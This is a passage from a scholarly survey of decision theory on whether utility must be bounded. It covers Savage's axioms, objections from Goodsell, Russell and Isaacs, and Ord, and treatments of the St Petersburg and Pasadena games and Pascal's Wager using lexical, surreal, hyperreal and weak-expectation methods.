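Menger's argument gives people who dislike the paradox a motive for bounding utility, but it doesn't show that a rational person's utility has to be bounded. A better argument comes from the theory in Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972), first published in 1954. Savage starts with a person's preferences among acts, each of which has some outcome in every state of the world, and derives both probabilities and utilities from seven axioms.

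Three of the axioms matter most here. The sure-thing principle (P2) makes the comparison of two acts depend only on the states in which their outcomes differ. P6 requires the states to be finely divisible, so there are events of every probability. P7 covers acts with infinitely many possible outcomes. If one act is at least as good as every outcome a second act might have, it is at least as good as the second act. Likewise, if it is at least as bad as every such outcome, it is at least as bad as the second act.

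Decision theorists credit Fishburn's *Utility Theory for Decision Making* (1970) with the proof that these axioms imply bounded utility. A short argument for an upper limit goes as follows.

1. Suppose that utility has no upper limit. Divide the states into events with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Let act A have an outcome with a utility of at least 2ⁿ on the nth event, and let each outcome be better than the one before.
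2. Pick any single outcome y. Cut A off after enough events, and put A's first outcome in place of all the later ones. The result is a finite gamble with a higher expected utility than y.
3. On the states after the cut, every outcome of A is at least as good as the substitute. By P7 and the sure-thing principle, A is at least as good as the finite gamble, so A is better than y. Since y could be anything, A is better than every outcome.
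4. Let act B be the same as A, except that on the first event it has A's second outcome, which is better. By the sure-thing principle, B is better than A.
5. But A is better than every outcome that B might have. By P7, A is at least as good as B, which contradicts step 4.

Reversing the argument gives a lower limit on utility. P7 is the decisive axiom, because the others only help to construct two acts that P7 can't rank consistently. Goodsell (2023) explains in *Unbounded Utility* that P7 is appealing because a prospect's value ought to lie somewhere between the values of its possible outcomes. The St Petersburg game breaks that rule, since every possible payoff is worth less than the game itself.

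*Normative* arguments of this kind are sometimes credited to the wrong axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms among those that imply bounded utility, on the ground that continuity rules out infinite values. But continuity doesn't limit how large finite values can be, as the example of the dial showed. *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* points out that their theorem covers only lotteries with finitely many outcomes. The limit follows when a person must also maximise expected utility over lotteries with infinitely many outcomes.

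Savage's result can also count against his axioms. *Utility need not be bounded* warns that the argument for a limit can be circular, because anyone who prefers these axioms for implying a limit needs some other reason to believe in the limit. P7 has some appeal of its own, so the argument isn't circular for everyone. But a person who accepts that the St Petersburg game is better than each of its truncated versions will see the game as a counterexample to P7. She has to decide which of these two plausible ideas about infinite gambles to give up.

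Several theorists have built systems without the limit:

- Fishburn (1975), in *Unbounded Expected Utility*, gives axioms under which every prospect in a chosen set has a finite expected utility, although some have infinitely many outcomes and utility may be unbounded.
- *An Axiomatic Model of Unbounded Utility Functions* (1986) relaxes Savage's assumption that a person can rank all acts.
- Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, uses a condition that he calls truncation-continuity. His theory has room for normal distributions and any others with a finite mean.

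These systems show that a theory can handle many infinite gambles without bounding utility. They don't show how to value the St Petersburg game.

### Who defends a limit

Savage accepted the limit, and Goodsell counts Barry Nalebuff among its later defenders. Kenneth Arrow recommended it in 1970 because he thought decision theory needed it to avoid the St Petersburg paradox. On Goodsell's account, von Neumann and Morgenstern, and later Jeffrey, set no limit on how good an outcome can be, but denied that any one gamble could have payoffs of unlimited utility.

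Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, find most of the arguments for bounded utility weak. A theory of rationality has to cover people who might have unbounded utilities, even if real people's utilities may be bounded. Mathematical convenience is no reason to think that a preference is irrational. They also distrust the intuition that paying a great deal for a tiny chance of an enormous prize would be foolish, because people judge large numbers badly. In one experiment, people were willing to pay no more to save 20,000 birds than others were to save 2,000.

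They also reject Joyce's argument that unbounded utilities lead to prospects of infinite utility, and that infinite utilities violate dominance. They reply that infinite utilities do violate dominance in arithmetic where infinity plus one is still infinity, but that there are other infinite numbers that become larger when one is added.

Russell and Isaacs defend a weaker requirement, Limitedness, which forbids any endless sequence of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the one before, compared with some baseline. One prospect is at least twice as good as another if a 50% chance of it, with the baseline otherwise, is at least as good as getting the other for sure. Limitedness follows from a version of the Countable Sure-Thing Principle, which concerns preferences that hold whatever the answer to a question turns out to be. Limitedness excludes the St Petersburg prizes but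 allows some infinite values, which bounded utilities stacked in lexical order can represent. So even this argument, which seems to be the best one available, doesn't establish that every rational person has a single bounded utility function.

### A chocolate bar against billions of lives

The main drawback of a limit is that once utility is near it, enormous further goods count for almost nothing. Goodsell illustrates this with an argument he traces to Vann McGee. A fair coin determines which of two worlds will exist. On heads, there is one person, who has a happy life. On tails, a vast number of people are born, but only one in a hundred survives infancy to lead a happy life. A decision-maker can arrange either for the solitary person to get a chocolate bar if the coin lands heads, or for all the infants to survive if it lands tails.

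Let the chocolate bar be worth 1 unit. If happy lives can contribute only a limited amount of utility, then some number of survivors brings the total within 0.01 of the limit. With that many survivors, the chocolate bar adds ½ × 1 = 0.5 to the expected utility, and saving everyone else adds at most ½ × 0.01 = 0.005. The decision-maker should therefore choose the chocolate, which Goodsell finds ridiculous.

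A defender of a limit might answer that nobody has reliable intuitions about numbers this large. But the bird experiment suggests that people care too little about large numbers, so this bias can't explain why saving the infants seems so much better. If anything, it is a reason to distrust the intuitions that favour a limit.

Another of Goodsell's cases is easier to answer. Suppose ten billion people are in danger, in a billion groups of ten. One option is certain to save one person in each group, and the other has an even chance of saving everybody. For any single group, an even chance of saving all ten seems better than saving one. But if the value of saving a billion lives is already near the limit, the gamble is worth only about half as much as the sure option.

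The defender can point out that a single coin decides the fate of all the groups, so the gamble carries an even chance that everyone dies. If each group had its own coin, about five billion people would almost certainly survive, and a bounded function would normally favour the gambles too. Treating these two situations differently is not absurd. But this reply doesn't help with the chocolate bar, where no such risk explains the verdict.

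### Where the limit lies

Savage's axioms don't determine where the limit is. It might correspond to a million happy lives or to 10⁵⁰, and either figure seems arbitrary. A defender can reply that utility only represents a person's preferences, so its limit is no more arbitrary than her other tastes. She also doesn't have to pick a point at which goods stop mattering, because a smooth curve has no such point. This reply is fair when the preferences concern her own life, but less convincing when the outcomes are other people's lives, since the value of saving them doesn't seem to be a matter of taste.

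Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, objects that a limit on utility, though meant to solve a problem about infinite cases, changes how we rank options "even in finite cases". For example, a person with bounded utility can't hold that an extra happy life adds the same value however many others there are. If saving a billion people has more than 99 per cent of the greatest possible utility, then saving them for sure must be better than a 99 per cent chance of saving a trillion, even though neither option involves anything infinite. Ord thinks it would be "rash" to revise our judgements about finite cases while other ways of handling infinite values remain largely unexplored.

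Part of the disagreement is about the word "utility". Ord uses it for an amount of value that can be compared between people, while Savage uses it for a number that represents one person's preferences among gambles. Someone who prefers the sure billion can adopt a bounded utility function without changing her preference. Someone who prefers the gamble would have to change hers, and the only reasons the derivation above offers for changing it depend on gambles with infinitely many outcomes. Ord's objection is therefore strong if the claim is that rationality requires a limit, but weak if the claim is only that rationality permits one.

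The defender can also set the limit very high. For example, the curve v/(1 + v/L), used for values above zero with L equal to 10¹⁵, lowers a value of a million by only about one part in a billion, so everyday choices hardly change. With a limit this high, however, a one-in-a-billion chance of a prize near the limit is worth almost as much as a sure million. The chain of ever riskier bets still ends, but only after the bets have become very risky. Every limit is either low enough to distort choices between large finite goods or high enough to leave long shots with much of their old influence.

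Ord's alternative also has a drawback. It gives a St Petersburg ticket an infinite value, so a person should be willing to swap a guaranteed outcome of that value for the ticket, even though she is certain to regret it. Ord's best guess is that we have to give up the principle that forbids such swaps, which is close to Savage's P7.

### Infinite and indeterminate branches

This remedy assigns a finite utility to an outcome previously treated as infinite. In the first tree, option A gave 50 for sure, and option B gave 60 with probability 0.9. Suppose the 0.1 branch leads to salvation, which has the highest possible utility, 1,000. Option B is then worth 54 + 100 = 154. If A gave 70 instead of 50, B would be better only if the chance of salvation were greater than 1 in 94. If salvation had infinite utility, any positive chance of it would be enough.

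Limiting utility also removes the sum ∞ − ∞. With a 0.05 chance of the best outcome and a 0.05 chance of the worst, B is worth 54 if the lower limit is −1,000 and −146 if it is −5,000. The answer therefore depends on how bad the worst outcome is compared with how good the best one is, which the infinite values left unsettled.

Bounding utility does not capture the belief that salvation is infinitely better than any worldly good. The curve v/(1 + |v|) can rank salvation above every finite good by giving it a utility of exactly 1. But a finite good with a v of 999,999 then has a utility of 0.999999, so getting it for certain is better than a 99.9 per cent chance of salvation and nothing otherwise. A person who would never give up a chance of salvation for this good, however small the chance, has preferences that no bounded utility function can represent.

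A limit on utility can make an indeterminate outcome's missing value matter less, though it doesn't supply that value. If the 0.1 branch leads to an outcome whose utility x could be anything from −1,000 to 1,000, then B is worth between −46 and 154. A's 50 lies inside that range, so we still can't tell which option is better. But if the probability of the branch is below 1 in 106, B is better than A whatever x is. Without a limit, no positive probability would be small enough to guarantee this.

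Limiting utility still requires the outcome to have some utility within the limits. If the decision-maker can't rank the outcome against others at all, her preferences violate completeness, and she has no utility function, bounded or unbounded, that assigns it a value.

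## Giving infinite outcomes their own numbers

Infinite values can be written so that half of an infinite amount is less than the whole and adding 1 still makes a difference. Several decision theorists have used such values to keep infinite outcomes in the tree and fold it back in the usual way. Unlike bounded utility or the symbol ∞, these values can represent the preferences of someone who would never trade a chance of salvation for a worldly good but still cares how large the chance is.

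### Two numbers for each outcome

The simplest method gives every outcome a pair of numbers. Heaven is (1, 0), and a finite good worth x is (0, x). If hell is exactly as bad as heaven is good, it is (−1, 0). A gamble's value is the pair formed by averaging the first numbers and the second numbers separately. The gamble with the higher first number is better, and the second numbers matter only if the first are equal. This is called a lexical ordering because a dictionary also sorts words by their first letter before their second.

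*Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* traces such theories to Hausner and Thrall. In 1954, Hausner dropped continuity from the standard axioms and showed that lists of numbers, compared in this way, can represent preferences that satisfy the remaining axioms. Some preferences need lists with more than two places, or even infinitely many, but pairs are enough for Pascal's problem.

| Gamble | Average |
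|---|---|
| 0.01 chance of heaven, otherwise nothing | (0.01, 0) |
| Fair coin toss for the gamble above | (0.005, 0) |
| 0.01 chance of heaven, 0.02 chance of hell | (−0.01, 0) |
| A sure finite good worth a million | (0, 1,000,000) |

If God exists with probability 0.01, wagering outright now beats tossing a coin over whether to wager, which answers Hájek's objection. Wagering outright gives a 0.01 chance of the infinite reward, and the coin toss gives only 0.005. The gamble with the larger chance of hell, which would be worth ∞ − ∞ in the old arithmetic, now has a negative value, worse than any finite loss.

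Finite differences also matter again. Three coin flips that all bring heaven on heads, and 0, 10,000 and −10,000 respectively on tails, are worth (0.5, 0), (0.5, 5,000) and (0.5, −5,000), so the second is the best. Independence also holds, because mixing two gambles with the same third gamble changes both averages in the same way. A decision-maker can therefore fold back a finite tree without approving a plan she would abandon partway through.

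Continuity does fail, as Lehmann shows with (1, 10), which lies between (0, 0) and (2, 0). Every mixture of those two has 0 as its second coordinate, so none is exactly as good as (1, 10). An even chance of each comes to (1, 0), which is slightly worse than (1, 10), and any higher chance of (2, 0) makes the mixture better than (1, 10).

The method's drawback is that any positive difference in the first number outweighs every finite good. Take the tree in which option A gives 50 and option B gives 60 with probability 0.9, heaven with probability 0.05 and hell with probability 0.05. A is worth (0, 50) and B is worth (0, 54), so B is better by 4 finite units. If the chance of heaven rises by a billionth, B is better whatever finite good A offers. If it falls by a billionth, A is better even if it brings an enormous finite loss. Exact ties in the first number are surely rare for someone who thinks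 that everything she does has some effect on her chance of heaven. Her actions no longer all tie, as they did under the old arithmetic, but her finite goods still almost never affect which action is best.

In *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization*, Lehmann proposes a rule that also uses infinite utilities but ignores finite differences beside them. One positive value counts as larger than another only if the difference is more than an infinitesimal fraction of the larger value. A better chance of heaven is still preferred, but 10,000 on tails no longer matters if heads brings heaven. This fits his view that a person in a lottery for a holiday may not care about the consolation prize. Unlike in ordinary expected utility theory or a lexical ordering, the zero point of the scale also matters. For example, 2 ranks above 1, but they tie if the same infinite amount is added to both.

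Lexical rules can also arise from infinitesimal probabilities. In *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility*, Hammond considers trees whose branches may have such probabilities, partly because his earlier theory couldn't deal properly with branches of probability zero. He derives a lexical form of expected utility from axioms about consistent behaviour in these trees.

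### Russell's theorem

Hausner's axioms concern mixtures of finitely many prospects. Russell (2020), in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, asks what else has to be true if a lottery can have infinitely many outcomes, as the St Petersburg game does. He keeps completeness and transitivity but not continuity. His main axiom, Countable Independence, extends ordinary independence to infinite mixtures:

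- Take two lists of lotteries, finite or infinite, and pair them off. Mix each list using the same probabilities.
- If every lottery on the first list is no better than its partner, the first mixture is no better than the second.
- If, in addition, some lottery with a positive probability is worse than its partner, the first mixture is worse.

Russell proves that a person's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if lexical utilities of a particular kind represent those preferences. Each outcome gets a sequence of numbers, all between −1 and 1, and the person ranks lotteries by averaging the numbers in each place and comparing the averages in order. The sequence can be infinite, and can even have further places after an infinite run of earlier ones, as long as any two different sequences have a first place at which they differ.

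The limits of −1 and 1 are needed because of the St Petersburg game. If the second place, the one for finite goods, had no upper limit, there could be a St Petersburg game, X, that is better than each of its prizes. X is a mixture of its prizes, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. It is also a mixture of copies of itself with the same probabilities, because a half chance of X, a quarter chance of X and so on add up to X. Every prize is worse than X, so by Countable Independence the mixture of prizes is worse than the mixture of copies. Both mixtures are X, so X would be worse than itself.

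A similar argument rules out an endless sequence of heavens, each infinitely better than the last. A gamble with some chance of each heaven would be better than all of them, which would lead to the same contradiction. There must therefore be a highest level of heaven, although there need not be a lowest. As Russell and Isaacs point out, a person may give today's happiness lexical priority over tomorrow's, tomorrow's over the next day's, and so on forever. But she can't treat each day's happiness as infinitely more important than the previous day's.

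Russell concludes that infinite outcomes and unbounded finite ones are separate problems. Countable Independence allows infinite outcomes but rules out unbounded finite ones, so giving up continuity, which Hájek and Nover had suggested might solve the St Petersburg paradox, doesn't solve it by itself. A person who accepts Russell's axioms can still assign heaven the value (1, 0), but she has to measure finite goods on a bounded scale.

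The complaints about bounded utility then apply again within each place. Russell and Isaacs discuss a case from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, in which Methuselah says that for any positive probability, however small, there is some number of extra years such that he would prefer that chance of getting them to a sure dollar. This sounds coherent. But if no finite number of years is infinitely better to him than a dollar, neither a bounded utility nor a sequence of bounded utilities can represent his preference. Russell and Isaacs say they find such cases moving and don't know what to make of them. The theorem gives someone a reason to accept the limits only if they are more confident in Countable Independence than they are that Methuselah's preference is reasonable.

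### Ratios of utilities

Bartha's *Taking Stock of Infinite Value* (2007) keeps the rule of maximising expected utility but gives up the idea that an outcome has a utility by itself. It uses relative utilities, which generalise the ratio of one utility to another. In the finite theory, such a ratio requires a baseline. If a gamble with a 0.3 chance of B and a 0.7 chance of the baseline is as good as A, then A is 0.3 times as far above the baseline as B is. If every such gamble with a positive chance of B, however small, is better than A, then B is infinitely better than A relative to that baseline.

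Suppose the baseline is nothing and salvation is the standard of comparison. A wager with a 0.01 chance of salvation then has a relative utility of 0.01, a coin toss for that wager has 0.005, and any worldly good has 0, so the outright wager ranks highest. If the standard is a worldly good instead, the wager and the coin toss both have infinite relative utility, so that standard can't rank one above the other.

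Changing the baseline also recovers finite differences. Consider three coin flips that all bring salvation on heads, but on tails bring nothing, 5,000 and 10,000 respectively. The three are equal when salvation is the standard and receiving nothing is the baseline. If the first flip is the baseline instead, the third is twice as far above it as the second is.

Bartha claims that relative utilities remove both the objection from mixed strategies and Hájek's worry that any repaired Wager is unfaithful to Pascal. Oppy, in *Infinity in Pascal's Wager*, objects that the framework assumes nobody can have an infinitesimal degree of belief. If a person can value something infinitely, it is unclear why she can't also have an infinitesimal degree of belief in something. A theory that permits both has to assign a value to an infinitesimal chance of an infinite good, which requires numbers that can be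 multiplied together.

### Surreal numbers

The surreal numbers, discovered by the mathematician John Conway, can be multiplied in this way. Conway makes each number from two sets of earlier numbers, written {L | R}, where every number in L is less than every number in R. The new number is the simplest one between the two sets. If both sets are empty, the new number is 0. Then {0 | } is 1, and { | 0} is −1. With all the whole numbers on the left, {0, 1, 2, … | } is an infinite number, ω.Adding ω on the right gives {0, 1, 2, … | ω}, which is ω − 1. This is smaller than ω but still larger than every whole number. Similarly, {0 | 1, 1/2, 1/4, …} is 1/ω, which is greater than zero but smaller than all the fractions on the right.

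The ordinary rules of arithmetic apply to all of these numbers. Half of ω is less than ω, ω + 1 is more than ω, and ω − ω is 0. Chen and Rubio's coin, which brings infinite utility on heads and infinite disutility on tails, is therefore worth 0.9ω − 0.1ω = 0.8ω if the probability of heads is 0.9, and −0.8ω if the probability of tails is 0.9.

Chen and Rubio prove a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem in which both utilities and probabilities can be surreal. Completeness and transitivity are unchanged, and continuity holds because the matching probability can be infinitesimal. If salvation is worth ω, a dollar 1 and nothing 0, a 1/ω chance of salvation is worth exactly a dollar, whereas the original puzzle had no matching probability. Infinitesimal probabilities can also have a behavioural meaning. Chen and Rubio imagine Blaise, who has a ticket for salvation that he wouldn't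 sell at any price. Strong evidence that the ticket is fake persuades him to sell it for a finite sum, but not to give it away, because he now assigns an infinitesimal probability to its being genuine.

The next example adds rival gods. Zeus gives his followers infinite utility and damns everyone else, Athena rewards everyone, and Apollo rewards atheists and damns the rest. A life in a world without gods is worth 100.

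| Probabilities of Zeus, Athena, Apollo and no god | Following Zeus | Atheism |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.7ω + 10 | −0.1ω + 10 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.1ω + 50 | 0.3ω + 50 |

The best choice depends on the probabilities, and therefore on the evidence for each god. Chen and Rubio conclude that the Wager is mathematically coherent but can't achieve its supporters' aim of making religion rational for anyone who gives God any chance at all. The most probable god isn't always the best choice. If a god gives good followers ω² and bad ones ω, a person may do better with a less likely god whose rules she expects to keep.

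Infinitesimal probabilities also allow a finite bribe to outweigh a better chance of an infinite reward. Theresa thinks that Odin exists with probability 0.6 and Ra with probability 0.4, and each offers his followers ω. Following Odin is better by 0.2ω, so no finite amount of money could bribe her to follow Ra. But if the two probabilities differed by 1/ω, following Odin would be better by only 1, and two dollars would be enough. Chen and Rubio concede that their theory can't describe a person who refuses every such bribe, however small the difference in probability.

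Their theory covers only trees with finitely many possible states, so it gives no value to the St Petersburg or Pasadena games. Valuing those games requires a rule for adding up an infinite list of terms when the sum may be an infinite number.

### Ord's infinite sums

Ord proposes using the hyperreal numbers to give infinite outcomes their own values. Each hyperreal is represented by a sequence of ordinary numbers. The number 5 is 5, 5, 5, ..., and the sequence 1, 2, 3, ... is an infinite number that Ord calls ω, which is different from Conway's ω. Addition, multiplication and comparison all work position by position. ω is greater than 5 because its terms are greater than 5 at every position after the fifth.

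Two sequences represent the same number if they agree at a "large" set of positions. Any set that leaves out only finitely many positions is large, but this doesn't settle every case, since the odd positions and the even positions each leave out infinitely many. A rule called an ultrafilter settles the rest. For every set of positions, it counts either the set or its complement as large, and the overlap of two large sets is always large. The axiom of choice implies that such ultrafilters exist, but nobody can fully specify one.

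Ord values an infinite sum by its sequence of running totals. The totals of 1 + 1 + 1 + ... are 1, 2, 3, ..., so the sum is ω. The totals of 2 + 2 + 2 + ... are twice as large, so that sum is 2ω. An endless life with k units of happiness a day is therefore worth kω.

To value the St Petersburg game, Ord goes through the possible utilities in order and multiplies each by its probability.

| Utility | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
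|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility × probability | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Running total | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The running total goes up by 1 each time the utility reaches a power of 2. At position n, it is the logarithm of n to base 2, rounded down, or ⌊log₂ n⌋. The game is therefore worth ⌊log₂ ω⌋. This is infinite, because the totals eventually pass every finite number, but it is small compared with ω. At the millionth position, the sequence for ω has reached 1,000,000 and the sequence for the game only 19.

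A Pascalian prospect with a probability p of an eternity worth kω is worth pkω. If k is 1 and p is one in a billion, the prospect's sequence has reached n divided by a billion at position n. It starts behind the St Petersburg game's sequence, but by the trillionth position it has reached 1,000 while the game's has reached 39, and it stays ahead from then on. A one-in-a-billion chance of heaven is therefore better than a St Petersburg ticket, as is any other positive real probability of heaven. Ord calls values like the game's "lesser infinities". They come in infinitely many sizes, such as √ω and the cube root of ω, with others between any two. Finite lists of real numbers in lexical order, where (a, b) corresponds to aω + b, cannot represent them.

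The value of some sums depends on the ultrafilter. The running totals of 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + ... are 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3, .... At odd positions the total is (n + 1)/2, and at even positions it is −n/2. The sum is therefore ω/2 + 1/2 if the ultrafilter makes the odd positions large, and −ω/2 if it makes the even positions large. An arbitrary choice determines whether the sum is infinitely good or infinitely bad. This same sum is the expected value of a gamble in which a player wins n × 2ⁿ if the first heads comes on an odd toss n, and loses that amount if it comes on an even one.

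Ord prefers to accept only what is true on every ultrafilter. It is then indeterminate whether this sum is positive, but the sum definitely isn't finite, and adding 7 to one of its terms definitely raises it by 7. This seems more honest than picking an ultrafilter, and it still lets a person prefer an improved version of a gamble to the original, even if she can't rank the original against getting nothing. Ord also mentions averaging over ultrafilters, but he hasn't found a satisfactory way to define such averages. The average of the two answers here is 1/4, which several older summation methods also give for this series.

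### How the grouping of terms changes the answer

A second kind of arbitrariness affects even the St Petersburg game. Each toss contributes 1, so adding the terms by toss gives 1 + 1 + 1 + ... = ω, which is infinitely more than the ⌊log₂ ω⌋ that comes from adding them by utility. A ticket is then as good as an eternity with one unit of happiness a day, whereas adding by utility makes it worse than a one-in-a-billion chance of that eternity. Ord adds by utility but acknowledges that other arrangements may give incompatible answers. His comparison between Pascal's prospect and the game is therefore only as well justified as his choice to add by utility.

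Adding by utility also means that doubling every prize in the game doesn't exactly double its value. The first contribution becomes 2 at a utility of 4, the next is 2 at a utility of 8, and so on. The doubled game is therefore worth 2⌊log₂ ω⌋ − 2, which is 2 less than twice the value of the original. If every prize triples, the game is worth either 3 or 6 less than three times the original, depending on the ultrafilter. Ord recognises that the method doesn't guarantee that a gamble with twice the utility in every state is twice as good.

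The shortfall of 2 follows from the game's structure. If the first toss is tails, the original game turns into the doubled one, so any value V that doubles with the prizes has to equal 1 + V. The old ∞ does, but no hyperreal or surreal number can, because adding 1 always makes such a number larger. With the shortfall, the equation holds, since half of 2 plus half of (2⌊log₂ ω⌋ − 2) is ⌊log₂ ω⌋. Ord suggests that adding over probabilities instead of utilities might yield a value that is linear in both, but no hyperreal or surreal number can be for this game. A theory that restores ordinary arithmetic to infinite values cannot keep both the rule that doubling every prize doubles a gamble's value and the rule that folding back averages the values of the branches.

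Ord lists several other limitations:

- The method looks at running totals only at a grid of points, and ignores anything that happens between them. This matters when the sum is an integral.
- He has no principled reason to use ω as the unit of infinity, though he suggests that people could simply adopt it, as they once adopted a platinum rod as the metre.
- When an integral approaches a point at which a function becomes infinite, he has no principled reason for stopping exactly 1/ω short of it.
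- A sum up to ω runs past all the finite positions. Stopping at ω/2 would also have covered them, and there is no smallest infinite hyperreal at which to stop.
- The method adds up infinitely many finite terms, not infinitely many infinite ones. A future with ω units of utility at every moment ought to be worth ω², but the method already gives that value to the future 1, 3, 5, ..., which is worse at every moment.

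The last limitation affects decision trees. A decision-maker can average two or three branches with hyperreal values, but the method gives her no way to value a chance point with infinitely many branches if those branches have infinite values. It also doesn't determine what salvation is worth if salvation isn't a sum of finite parts.

### A value that no outcome could have

Russell and Isaacs argue that no number system can determine the value of the St Petersburg game. The game is better than any finite amount, but worse than any outcome that is better than every finite amount. Every outcome is therefore either better or worse than the game, and none is exactly as good.

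Adding new outcomes doesn't solve the problem of valuing the St Petersburg game. A bet that pays a dollar if a die shows six is worth a sixth of a dollar, and although no coin has that value, somebody could mint one. No added outcome would match the St Petersburg game in this way, because the argument applies to any outcome that anyone might add, whether its utility is a real, surreal or hyperreal number or a list. Russell and Isaacs call this bad news for any theory that adds exotic utilities to the standard one, and they name Chen and Rubio's as an example. Chen and Rubio's present theory leaves the game out, so in practice this is a warning about how they might extend it.

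Ord's theory is directly affected because it gives the game a value. One response he considers is to accept that a person might swap a guaranteed outcome of that value for a ticket. Another is to deny that any guaranteed outcome can be worth a lesser infinity, which would make the game better than every finite outcome and worse than every infinite one. But some possible futures seem to have such values. The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that a civilisation with limited energy could live forever by hibernating for longer and longer periods between spells of activity. By Ord's method, its future might be worth only about log ω. To deny that value, Ord would have to treat sums over time differently from sums over chances, and he wants one method for both.

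The argument is less damaging if the number is only an index, a label for a gamble's place in a ranking. Chen and Rubio take this view of utilities in reply to another objection, Hájek's complaint that if salvation is worth ω, then ω² makes it look trivial. They answer that a number's existence doesn't imply that anything has that value, and that one could just as well give an apple ω and salvation ω². Rizza (2015) offers some mathematical support for the index view. He shows that in suitable extensions of the real numbers, uncountably many utility functions represent the same lexical ordering, so the ordering doesn't pick out one of them as correct.

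On this view, ⌊log₂ ω⌋ ranks the game above every finite good and below every positive real chance of heaven, but doesn't imply that an outcome with the same number could exist. Russell and Isaacs's argument depends on such an outcome, which they get by treating the utilities themselves as possible prizes. Someone who uses numbers only to rank the gambles she faces has no reason to accept that step. So the argument refutes the claim that the game has a fair price, but not the use of the number as an index.

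Ord wants to show that options still have values in infinite cases, but an index is a label that no outcome could share, which is a weak form of value. Indices also can't be used to fold back every tree. Independence allows a decision-maker to average the labels when there are finitely many branches, but with infinitely many she would need Countable Independence. Russell and Isaacs prove that complete and transitive preferences satisfy that axiom exactly when every prospect could have an outcome equal to it in value. Anyone who keeps the St Petersburg game in her ranking and gives it an index therefore has to reject Countable Independence.

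## Comparing options without computing expected values

A decision-maker who can tell which of two options is better doesn't need a number for each. The Altadena game pays 1 more than the Pasadena game on every result, so it is better, whatever either game is worth. Several decision theorists have built rules around such comparisons. All of these rules let finite utilities grow without limit, and some also assign a value to games that have no expected utility.

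### Averaging the differences

In Colyvan's relative expectation theory, published in 2008, the decision-maker subtracts one option's payoff from the other's in every state and then averages the differences. The usual calculation averages each option's payoffs first and then compares the averages. In Goodsell's example, X pays 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, while Y pays 6 for heads and 2 for tails. The differences are 4 and −2, which average 1, so X is better by 1. Expected utility gives the same answer, because X is worth 5 and Y is worth 4.

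Averaging the differences between two options state by state can rank them even when their separate averages don't exist. The Altadena game pays 1 more than the Pasadena game in every state, so it is better by exactly 1. The method also works when neither option dominates the other. The altered Petrograd game pays 1 more than the St Petersburg game unless the first heads comes on the hundredth toss, when it pays 1 less. The average difference is 1 − 2/2¹⁰⁰, so the altered game is better by almost 1.

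Subtraction also cancels any problematic payoffs that two options share. Goodsell retells an example from Hájek and Smithson in which someone chooses between pizza and Chinese food. There is a tiny chance that a meteorite will strike before dinner arrives and send everyone to heaven for a number of days set by a St Petersburg game. Both dinners therefore have infinite expected utility. But the days in heaven are the same either way, so they cancel, and the choice depends on the food.

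An undefined value doesn't cancel when only one of the options contains it. The rule can't rank the Pasadena game against a sure payoff, because subtracting a fixed amount from the game's payoffs leaves their average undefined. It also can't rank the options in the earlier tree, where A gives 50 and B gives 60 with probability 0.9 and a Pasadena game otherwise. If B leads to the Pasadena game, the difference between B and A is a Pasadena payoff minus 50, which has an undefined average.

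The rule also requires information that a decision tree usually leaves out, namely whether the options depend on the same chance events. Let option C be the same as B but with 70 in place of 60. If both lead to the same Pasadena game, played with the same coin, C is better by 0.9 × 10 = 9. If each leads to its own game with its own coin, the difference on that branch is one Pasadena payoff minus another, which has no expectation. The tree is the same in both cases, because it shows only the payoffs and probabilities for each option.

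### Averaging over many plays

In *Strong and weak expectations*, Easwaran (2008) suggests a price for the Pasadena game itself. He accepts Fine's result that the standard axioms are consistent with any price, but thinks the long-run results of repeated play may limit what a single play is worth.

A game's average winnings over repeated plays can converge in two senses. The game has a strong expectation of v if, with probability 1, the average converges to v as the number of plays grows. It has a weak expectation of v if, for any margin of error, the probability that the average of n plays is within that margin of v approaches 1 as n grows. A finite strong expectation is the same as an ordinary expected value, so the Pasadena game, which has no expected value, has no finite strong expectation either. It does have a weak expectation of ln 2, or about 0.69.

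*Decision theory without finite standard expected value* (Vallentyne and Lauwers, 2014) sets out the two conditions a game must meet to have a finite weak expectation.

- Its tails must be thin, meaning that x times the probability of a payoff larger than x in size approaches zero as x grows.
- If every payoff larger than x is replaced by zero, the expected value of what remains must approach a fixed number as x grows.

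In the Pasadena game, the nth payoff is 2ⁿ/n in size, and the probability of getting a larger payoff is 1/2ⁿ. Multiplying the two gives 1/n, which approaches zero as n grows. For sizes between the nth payoff and the next, the product rises but never exceeds 2/(n + 1). If the player ignores all payoffs after the nth, the first n terms of the series remain, and their total approaches ln 2. The method adds the terms in order of the payoffs' size, not in the order of the tosses. It therefore gives the same answer if a dart throw replaces the coin tosses, or if someone drops the cards that list the payoffs and they end up in a different order.

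This gives the tree a solution. Option B has a weak expectation of 54 + 0.1 × 0.69, or about 54.07, which is higher than A's 50. Altadena's weak expectation is 1.69, still 1 higher than Pasadena's 0.69.

The argument for using these numbers is that, after enough plays, a person who pays slightly more than 0.69 per play will very probably be behind, and one who pays slightly less will very probably be ahead. Vallentyne and Lauwers find this compelling, but Alexander (2011), in *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, uses a modified Pasadena game to argue that a weak expectation can be a very poor measure of what one play is worth, and that nobody should use it for that purpose without further information. Sprenger and Heesen also deny that weak expectations set a rational price when utility is unbounded. They would rather bound utility, and show that people with different bounded utilities will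 eventually agree on the price of a game that pays the average of many Pasadena plays, even if they disagree about a single play.

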